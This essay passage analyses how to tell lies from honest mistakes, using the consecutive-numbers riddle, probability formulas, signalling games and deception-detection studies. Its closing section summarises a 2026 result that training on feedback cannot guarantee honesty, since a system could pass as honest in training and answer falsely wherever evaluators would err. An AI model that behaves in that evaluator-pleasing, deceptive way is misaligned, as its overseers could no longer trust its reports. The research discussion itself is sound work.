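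Each state is a pair with Anne's number first, so the actual state is (2,3). Anne cannot tell it from (2,1), because with a 2 she knows only that Bill has 1 or 3. Bill cannot tell it from (4,3). In (2,1), Bill would also consider (0,1) possible, and in (4,3), Anne would also consider (4,5) possible. This chain of states continues upward without end, but it stops at (0,1), because with a 0 Anne would know that Bill has 1.

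Anne's "I do not know your number" rules out (0,1). If Bill had 1, he would now know that she has 2, so his "I do not know your number" rules out (2,1). Anne, who has 2, can then conclude that he has 3. If she had 4, she would still be undecided between 3 and 5, so when she says that she knows his number, Bill can conclude that she has 2.

For now, "I know your number" means that the speaker has a correct belief about the other's number. The formulas below concern what Anne says to Bill, with a standing for Anne and b for Bill.

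### Anne opens with a lie

Now suppose Anne's first words are "I know your number". The table assumes that Bill believes her if he considers it possible that she is sincere.

| State | Anne considers possible | Bill considers possible | Anne's "I know your number" | What Bill concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | he has 1 | she has 0 or 2 | true | she has 0, which is right |
| (2,1) | he has 1 or 3 | she has 0 or 2 | a lie | she has 0, which is wrong |
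| (2,3) | he has 1 or 3 | she has 2 or 4 | a lie | she lied |
| (4,3) | he has 3 or 5 | she has 2 or 4 | a lie | she lied |

Her statement is a lie in the last three states because she considers two numbers possible for him and, being introspective, believes that she does not know which one he has. She cannot be bluffing, since she has an opinion on whether she knows his number.

When Anne has a 2, whether Bill catches her lie depends on his own number. If he has a 3, he can work out that she has 2 or 4 and that she doesn't know his number in either case. He therefore knows that she knows her statement φ to be false (K_b K_a ¬φ), which is van Ditmarsch's condition for recognising a lie. If he has a 1, he can't rule out that she has 0 and is telling the truth, so the lie can fool him.

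Here initial common knowledge does justify the verdict, because the first false statement in a fair game cannot be an honest mistake.

Anne cannot always predict whether Bill will catch her. With a 2, she considers it possible that he has 1 and will believe her. With a 4, she knows that he has 3 or 5 and will catch her either way. Van Ditmarsch remarks informally that her lie therefore gives Bill a reason to think she has 2. This conclusion is weaker than the conclusion that she lied, because it assumes that she would lie only if she had some hope of success. A player who lies for fun or without thinking ahead might have 4.

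Bill may answer, "That's a lie." Van Ditmarsch first treats this as the end of the game, then considers allowing it as a further move. In (2,3), Anne did not know whether Bill had 1 or 3, but if he had 1, he would have believed her. If she takes his protest to be sincere, she can conclude that he has 3 and so knows the number she had falsely claimed to know.

If Bill is allowed to say "That's a lie", he can also say it falsely. In (0,1), Anne really does know his number. Van Ditmarsch writes that if Bill protests anyway, she knows that he is lying. This is right if Bill believed her. If he thought she might have 2, he had no opinion on whether she lied, and his accusation was a bluff. Because Anne knows that Bill has 1, she knows that he can't know she lied. To tell whether he was lying or bluffing, she also has to know whether he believed her.

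### Bill lies and Anne believes him

In van Ditmarsch's other scenario, Anne begins by truthfully saying, "I do not know your number." This rules out (0,1), as before. Bill is undecided between 2 and 4, so he should now say that he does not know her number either, but he says, "I know your number."

Anne considers it possible that he has 1. In that case, he would have been undecided between 0 and 2 until she spoke, and would now know that she has 2. She believes him, concludes that he has 1, and says, "I know your number." She is wrong, because he has 3, but she is sincere.

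Bill can work out Anne's number from her mistaken claim to know his. He knows that if she has 2, his lie will have made her believe that he has 1. If she has 4, she knows that he has 3 or 5 and that he couldn't know her number in either case. She would then recognize his lie but still not know his number, so she wouldn't claim to know it if she were sincere. Bill therefore concludes that she has 2.

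He has now learned her number, so he knows what he earlier falsely claimed to know, at least in the sense of having a true belief. He can now say "I know your number" sincerely.

Van Ditmarsch presents this scenario with credulous players. If a credulous Anne had 4, Bill's lie would make her beliefs inconsistent. Taken literally, the definitions would then count her as both sincere and lying when she said "I know your number", so Bill would have no reason to rule out (4,3). He can learn her number only if Anne, holding 4, would keep her beliefs consistent. A sceptical Anne would, so the rest of this section assumes that she is sceptical.

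### Anne could have lied back

Van Ditmarsch claims that Bill knows Anne's last statement was a mistake, not a lie, and again justifies this by initial common knowledge. But if Anne had caught Bill's lie, she could have made the same statement as a lie of her own. The table lists what has happened by the time she speaks, assuming that her first statement was truthful and that Bill has just said "I know your number".

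| State | What Anne makes of Bill's claim | What she believes about his number | If she says "I know your number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | she believes it, and it is true | he has 1 | she is sincere and right |
| (2,3) | she believes it, and it is a lie | he has 1 | she makes an honest mistake |
| (4,3) | she knows that it is a lie | he has 3 or 5 | she lies |
| (4,5) | she knows that it is a lie | he has 3 or 5 | she lies |
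| (6,5) | she knows that it is a lie | he has 5 or 7 | she lies |

Bill has 3, so he considers only the rows (2,3) and (4,3) possible. Her statement is false in both, so he knows that she does not know his number. But she is mistaken in one and lying in the other, and he hears the same words in both. Like the bicycle buyer after the mechanic's report, he cannot tell whether he heard a mistake or a lie.

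In van Ditmarsch's notation, Bill recognises a mistake if K_b(¬φ ∧ B_a φ) holds. The table establishes K_b ¬φ but not K_b B_a φ, because in (4,3) Anne does not believe what she says. Bill also needs the premise that she is sincere, or at least that she would not have said "I know your number" if she had 4. If he knows this, he can rule out (4,3) and conclude both that she is mistaken and what her number is. If he only assumes it, he is right in the actual state, but he would also have concluded that she was mistaken in (4,3) and been wrong.

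This premise is not part of the riddle's initial common knowledge, which covers the numbers and who has heard which. That knowledge could not include that both players always speak sincerely, because Bill has just lied and nobody can know something false. It could include that Anne is always sincere, with no such assumption about Bill, and then the claim would be correct. But this would add an assumption to the riddle, and an odd one when the other player is free to lie.

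Van Ditmarsch himself comes close to the counterexample. He notes that once each player suspects that the other may lie, any statement could be sincere or a lie, depending on the actual state, and that either scenario can start from any state. He goes through the four states for Anne's opening lie, but for Bill's lie he says only that similar variations exist. Starting Bill's scenario from (4,3) gives the case in which Anne lies back. He also acknowledges that his models do not include agents who change their strategy after detecting a lie.

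The verdict still fails when we consider the players' motives. When Anne opened with a lie, Bill could argue that she would not have tried it with a 4, because it was bound to fail. This time a lie with a 4 might succeed, as Bill's own lie might have. If she has 4 and Bill has 3, he will take her words as proof that she has 2 and believed him. If he has 5, he will catch her, because he can work out that she has 4 or 6, and in either case she knows he lied and still doesn't know his number.

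Van Ditmarsch suggests studying lying games in which players lose heavily if their lie is detected. If the penalty were high enough, Anne might keep quiet if she had 4, for fear that Bill had 5, and Bill could then rule out (4,3). But Bill took a similar risk when he lied, because with a 3 he considered it possible that she had 4 and would catch him. To rule out (4,3), he needs some reason to think that she is more cautious than he is.

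He also has to know whether she believes him. The table assumes that if Anne has 2, she believes him because she considers it possible that he is telling the truth. Suppose instead that she distrusts him and ignores his claim. Then if she has 2, she still can't tell whether he has 1 or 3, so her "I know your number" is a lie in (2,3) as well as in (4,3). If Bill knew she distrusted him, he would know that she was lying, even without knowing her number. If he does not know whether she believed him, three possibilities remain: she has 2 and is mistaken, she has 2 and is lying, or she has 4 and is lying.

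If Bill takes her at her word, he will believe that she is mistaken. A credulous Bill does this, and so does a sceptical Bill under the published test, because he considers it possible that she believes what she says. Van Ditmarsch's conclusion correctly describes what either of them believes after her statement. But this belief comes from Bill's rule for accepting statements, and his initial knowledge of the numbers does not support it. Under the sceptical test in van Ditmarsch's earlier version, Bill rejects her statement because he knows it is false, and he reaches no verdict on whether she is lying or mistaken.

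### What "I know your number" means

Anne's last statement is a mistake only on some readings of "know". Suppose that she has 2 and is convinced that Bill has 1.

If "I know your number" means only "I have a belief about your number", her statement is true, because she believes that he has 1. That belief is wrong, but she has not said which number she has in mind, so her statement is not false. If she had said "You have 1", it would have been an honest mistake on any reading.

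If her statement means "I have a true belief about your number", it is false, because he does not have the number she believes he has. She still believes the statement, because in the only state she considers possible, (2,1), he has 1 and she believes that he has 1. This is the reading on which she makes an honest mistake (¬φ ∧ B_a φ).

It is also the reading that van Ditmarsch uses. He translates "I do not know your number" as: for every number n, if Bill has n, then Anne does not believe that he has n. The opposite of this is that Anne believes Bill has the number he in fact has. (He notes that a statement about every number is infinitely long and so, strictly speaking, not a formula of his language.)

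On a stricter reading, "I know your number" means that Anne's information rules out every other number. If knowledge in this sense obeys S5, Anne knows that she does not know Bill's number, so her false claim is a lie whether she has 2 or 4, and Bill could be sure that she lied. But on this reading, players could rarely claim to know what they learn from each other's words. If Bill had 1 and heard Anne say "I do not know your number", he could not claim to know that she had 2 unless he knew that she was sincere, since she might have 0 and be lying. The riddle's original conversation works on this reading only if everyone knows that all the statements are true.

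The readings give the same result for Anne's opening lie because, at that point, the players believe only what they know. Having a belief about the other player's number, having a true belief about it and knowing it are therefore equivalent. The choice of reading starts to matter once Bill's lie gives Anne a false belief.

Reading her last statement in the weaker sense, as "I have a belief about your number", still leaves Bill in doubt. If she has 4, she is undecided between 3 and 5, so the statement is a lie in this sense as much as in the stronger one that van Ditmarsch uses, "I have a true belief about your number". Bill cannot tell whether she is lying or telling the truth on the weaker reading, or whether she is lying or mistaken on the stronger one.

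On that reading, if an Anne with 2 had wanted to hide that she thought Bill had 1, she could have said, "I do not know your number." This would have been a lie because she would have believed it to be false, even though it was true. Bill knows that she does not know his number, but he could not have taken the truth of her statement as a sign that she was honest. He would also have been wrong to infer that she had 4 and was still undecided.

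### Lies that become true later

Two of the lies in these scenarios later become true. In both cases the liar claims to know the other player's number, then works it out from that player's reply. Anne's opening lie becomes true when Bill protests, and Bill's lie becomes true when Anne believes it.

In van Ditmarsch's models, telling a lie leaves the speaker's arrows unchanged, so she learns nothing about the other's number by speaking. A false "I know your number" is therefore still false immediately afterwards, whether or not the addressee believes it, and can become true only after the addressee replies. A lie about the addressee's beliefs can become true at once because it can change those beliefs, as in the coin example with "or you believe that it does".

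Ågotnes and colleagues use "true lie" only for a false statement that becomes true because it is announced. Bill's lie does not qualify in a model where he is the speaker. Their main logic leaves out the speaker, so Bill would also hear the announcement that he knows Anne's number, and accepting it would make his beliefs inconsistent. If knowing means having a true belief, the announcement would then be true, but only because he would believe everything, including that she has 2. Ågotnes and colleagues do not find such cases very interesting, and concentrate on lies that everyone can accept without their beliefs becoming inconsistent.

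Their story of the two friends who go to a party is closer to Bill's lie, because in both cases a lie comes true only after a later step. But the facts change in the story, because the friends change their plans, while in the riddle the numbers stay the same and only the players' beliefs about them change.

Whether Bill's lie comes true depends on what "know" means and on Anne's number. If she has 2 and he believes her, his belief about her number is true. But if knowing requires ruling out 4, he still doesn't know her number unless he knows she was sincere. If she has 4 and has lied back, he wrongly believes she has 2. His original claim is still false, but he now believes it, so repeating "I know your number" would be an honest mistake rather than a lie.

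Suppose that in the actual state Bill repeats "I know your number" and both players then reveal their numbers. Anne sees that he has 3. She can work out that after her first statement he was undecided between 2 and 4, so she knows that his first "I know your number" was a lie. She cannot be sure whether the second was also a lie. If he believed her, he was sincere and right, but if he suspected that she had 4 and was lying back, he was still undecided and lied again. Bill sees that Anne has 2, so he can rule out that she had 4 and was lying. He can conclude that she was honestly mistaken if he knows that she believed him.

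## When the addressee has only probabilities

Bill had to know that Anne was sincere before he could call her last statement a mistake. Someone who hears a false statement rarely knows this about the speaker, but he may have a rough idea of how well informed she was and how often people in her position lie. From these he can estimate the probability that she lied.

### The chance that a false statement was a lie

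Suppose that a question has only two answers, such as whether the brakes are new or old, and that the speaker believes one of them. Let r be the probability that her belief is right, and l the probability that she says the opposite of what she believes. If she is equally likely to lie whether her belief is right or wrong, the four possible cases have these probabilities:

| | She says what she believes | She says the opposite |
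|---|---|---|
| Her belief is right | r(1−l): true and sincere | rl: a false lie |
| Her belief is wrong | (1−r)(1−l): an honest mistake | (1−r)l: a lie that happens to be true |

Once the buyer learns that her statement was false, only the lie in the first row and the honest mistake in the second remain. The probability that she lied is therefore the first of these divided by their sum:

P(lie | false) = rl / (rl + (1−r)(1−l))

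Let l be 0.02, so that the speaker lies once in 50 statements. If r is 0.95, then 10,000 statements include on average 190 false lies and 490 honest mistakes, and the probability that a false statement was a lie is 190/680, or about 0.28. If another speaker has the same l but an r of 0.999, then 100,000 of her statements include on average 1,998 false lies and 98 honest mistakes. The probability is now about 0.95, because she lies just as often as the first speaker but makes far fewer mistakes.

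| | l = 0.001 | l = 0.02 | l = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| r = 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| r = 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| r = 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| r = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lie is more probable than a mistake exactly when she lies more often than her beliefs are wrong (l > 1−r). If her beliefs are no better than coin tosses (r = 0.5), the probability that she lied is still l after her statement turns out to be false.

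As r approaches 1, honest mistakes disappear and the probability that a false statement is a lie approaches 1, provided that l is not zero. In a fair game, where nobody starts with a false belief, r equals 1, so any false statement is a lie, however rarely the players lie. If r is even slightly below 1, the frequency of lying matters a great deal. For example, if r is 0.999 and she lies only once in 10,000 statements, the probability that a false statement is a lie is only 0.09.

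The formula also gives the error rate from treating a nearly fair game as fair. If players misread their own cards once in 1,000 times and lie about them once in 50, an addressee who calls every false claim a lie will be wrong in about one accusation in 21. For a false claim to be a lie with probability 0.99 at the same lying rate, players could misread their cards only about once in 4,850 times.

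### Bluffs and doubtful facts

The formula leaves out bluffing because it assumes that the speaker has an opinion. Suppose one statement in ten comes from someone who has no opinion and picks an answer at random. Half of these bluffs will be false. If r is 0.95 and l is 0.02 for everyone else, a false statement has a 0.45 probability of being a bluff, 0.40 of being an honest mistake and 0.15 of being a lie. Raising r to 1 removes the mistakes but not the bluffs, as in the fair game where b did not know whether a had looked at the coin.

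It also assumes that the buyer is certain the statement was false. If the mechanic misjudges one set of brakes in 100, and r and l are again 0.95 and 0.02 with no bluffing, then after his report the probability that the seller was sincere and right is still about 0.12. The probability that she lied is 0.25, compared with 0.28 if the buyer were certain.

The buyer has to estimate r and l, and his conclusion can depend on which group of sellers he bases the estimates on. Private sellers in general may lie about brakes one time in 50, and sellers who refuse a test ride one time in five. If r is 0.95, a lie is improbable at the first rate and very likely at the second. The buyer can't use the formula to decide which group this seller belongs to.

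### What she stands to gain

The assumption that she lies equally often whatever she believes is wrong for most sales. A seller has a reason to call old brakes new, but hardly any to call new brakes old. The formula therefore needs two lying rates. If the brakes are old and she says that they are new, let l₁ be the probability that she says "new" when she believes they are old, and l₂ the probability that she says "old" when she believes they are new. Then:

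P(lie | the brakes are old and she says "new") = rl₁ / (rl₁ + (1−r)(1−l₂))

Suppose that half of all bicycles for sale have old brakes and that sellers lie only when they believe the brakes are old, in 4% of those cases. Sellers still lie in 2% of cases overall, but with r = 0.95, the probability that a false "new" was a lie rises from 0.28 to 0.43. A false "old" is now certainly an honest mistake, because sellers never say "old" when they believe the brakes are new.

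Game theorists study lies of this one-sided kind. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, gives an example in which a sender tells a receiver whether the state is 0 or 1. She always tells the truth in state 1, but in state 0 she sometimes claims that it is state 1. If the states are equally likely and she lies half the time in state 0, a third of her claims that it is state 1 are false. The receiver needs this figure to decide how far to trust such a claim. Once he learns that the state is 0, he no longer needs it to tell whether the claim was a lie, because the sender in Sobel's basic model observes the state and every false message is a lie. That model is therefore the case r = 1. Sobel notes that "false" and "believed false" differ only if the sender can have inaccurate beliefs.

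Sobel's results suggest that the buyer often can't work out the lying rate from what the seller stands to gain. When messages are free to send and the players share a language, there is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) that involves lies. But in a standard class of these games, any equilibrium outcome can also arise with a sender who never lies but is vague. For example, a seller might say only that the brakes are less than fifteen years old. The buyer can tell from her interests which lies would be worth telling, but to estimate how often she lies, he also needs to know how people in that market use words. If every seller exaggerates and every buyer allows for it, lies may be very common without misleading anyone.

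If the addressee deals with the same speaker repeatedly, her record can help, though less than he might hope. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, study people with inside information who move asset prices by making misleading announcements. Because their information is unreliable, the public has trouble learning whether they are honest, and opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

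Suppose all speakers are right 95% of the time, honest speakers never lie, and opportunists lie in one statement out of five. Honest speakers then say something false 5% of the time and opportunists 23%. If one speaker in ten is an opportunist, a single false statement raises the probability that the speaker is an opportunist from 10% to 34%, and three in a row raise it to 92%. True statements lower it again, and about seven of them cancel one false statement. The probability never reaches 100%, because an honest speaker could have produced the same record through mistakes alone. One false statement would be enough to identify an opportunist only if honest speakers were never wrong.

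### Evidence that separates a lie from a mistake

Further evidence multiplies the odds of a lie against a mistake by the ratio of the probability of finding that evidence if she lied to the probability of finding it if she was mistaken. When the two probabilities are equal, the evidence does not help distinguish a lie from a mistake.

If the buyer is already sure that the brakes are old, a second mechanic who confirms it doesn't help the buyer tell whether the seller lied. The seller's confident tone doesn't help much either, since a mistaken seller is confident too. But if the second mechanic adds that the brakes squealed so badly that anyone who rode the bicycle would have noticed, his report is evidence about what the seller knew.

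Proof of what she saw is usually the most valuable evidence, because it changes r for this particular statement. Suppose the buyer finds a letter in which a workshop told her in March that the brakes were ten years old, along with her reply. If this raises r from 0.95 to 0.999, the probability that she lied rises from 0.28 to 0.95, even though he has learned nothing about her character. A letter she never opened would not have this effect. If he instead finds that the previous owner gave her a forged invoice for new brakes, r may fall to 0.1 and the probability that she lied to about 0.002. General expertise is weaker evidence than either document. A professional dealer is usually right about the brakes she inspects, but she may not have inspected these, in which case she may have been bluffing.

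A run of errors in the seller's favour also points towards lying. Suppose that five statements in her advertisement are false and all five make the bicycle look better than it is. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, whereas a liar's false statements would nearly all be favourable. I would be careful with this argument, though, because honest errors are often not independent. If she took all five claims from the previous owner, who also wanted to sell, she may have repeated his lies without knowing it. A buyer who feels cheated also looks for claims that cost him money. He may never notice that she described a nearly new chain as worn, which would be good evidence that she was careless rather than dishonest.

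The buyer can also ask the seller how she knows the brakes are new. An honestly mistaken seller usually has a source and may be able to name the previous owner or produce the invoice. A liar has to refuse to answer, invent a source or cite a real one that she didn't believe. A seller who was bluffing may admit that she assumed the brakes were new.

Questions about her grounds also help because they concern matters on which she is less likely to be wrong. She can easily be mistaken about the age of the brakes, but if she says "I fitted them myself last month" and she did not, an honest mistake is hard to imagine. With r at 0.999 for her own recent actions and l still at 0.02, that false answer is a lie with a probability of 0.95. That probability does not carry over to her original statement, because she may have believed the previous owner about the brakes and invented the repair to sound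 more convincing. But someone willing to lie about her grounds is more likely than most to have lied about the brakes, so the false answer raises l for the earlier statement.

### What people can tell from watching a speaker

Many buyers would rely instead on how the seller looked and sounded. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combines the results of 206 published and unpublished documents on how well people detect lies this way. In these experiments, researchers have some people lie or tell the truth and ask others to judge which they are doing. The review covers 4,435 speakers and 24,483 judges, who did not know the speakers beforehand and had no training or technical aids. In a typical study, about 41 judges each assessed 16 statements, one from each of 16 speakers, with each statement lasting a little under a minute.

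On average the judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Results varied little between studies once Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance, and no group that sorted statements into lies and truths averaged above 73%. Judges who saw silent video were right only about half the time and did worse than those who read a transcript. Judges did somewhat better if they had previously been exposed to the speaker, at 56% against 52%.

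None of these figures measures how well people tell a lie from an honest mistake. The review sorts statements into lies and truths, with no category for sincere but false statements. Judges in these experiments don't know the facts when they decide whether the speaker is lying, whereas the buyer already knows that the statement was false.

If we assume that an honestly mistaken speaker looks just like a truthful one, since both believe what they say, we can still estimate how much the seller's manner would help the buyer. Judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive. If she seemed deceptive to him, the odds of a lie would therefore rise by a factor of about 1.2, and the probability would rise from 0.28 to 0.32. If she seemed honest, the probability would fall to 0.25. Even a single document showing what she knew would help him far more.

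The assumption may also be too generous. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers with a special incentive to be believed appeared less honest than those without one. They suggest that people who fear disbelief resemble the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying. An honestly mistaken seller facing an angry buyer has good reason to fear disbelief, and so may look like a liar.

Most of the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths. A later reanalysis, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), discusses the implications. With equal numbers, a judge who calls a statement a lie is right about 56% of the time. If only 2% of statements were lies and judges performed as before, such accusations would be right about 2.4% of the time. The buyer is in a better position because he learned from the mechanic, not from reading faces, that the statement was false.

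### A referee and his linesman

The distinction between lies and mistakes also matters in training AI systems to report what they believe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the speaker considers it the most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of the linesman's errors. With enough information and ability, the speaker's best guess is always right and the two notions coincide, which corresponds to r = 1. Friedl and colleagues prove, however, that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct during training. The proof assumes that an evaluator rewards the answers it thinks correct, that it would make mistakes in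 some situation outside training, and that training may produce any system that performs optimally on the training cases. One such system gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept, so it behaves exactly like an honest system during training but gives false answers where the evaluator would be wrong. The framework also assumes that developers and system describe the world with the same variables, and that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. The theorem concerns what training can guarantee in new situations and does not establish how probable it is that a particular false answer was dishonest. To judge one wrong call by the referee, we would need to know what the linesman told him and what he stood to gain. We could then reach a probable verdict, even though no training could have guaranteed his honesty.
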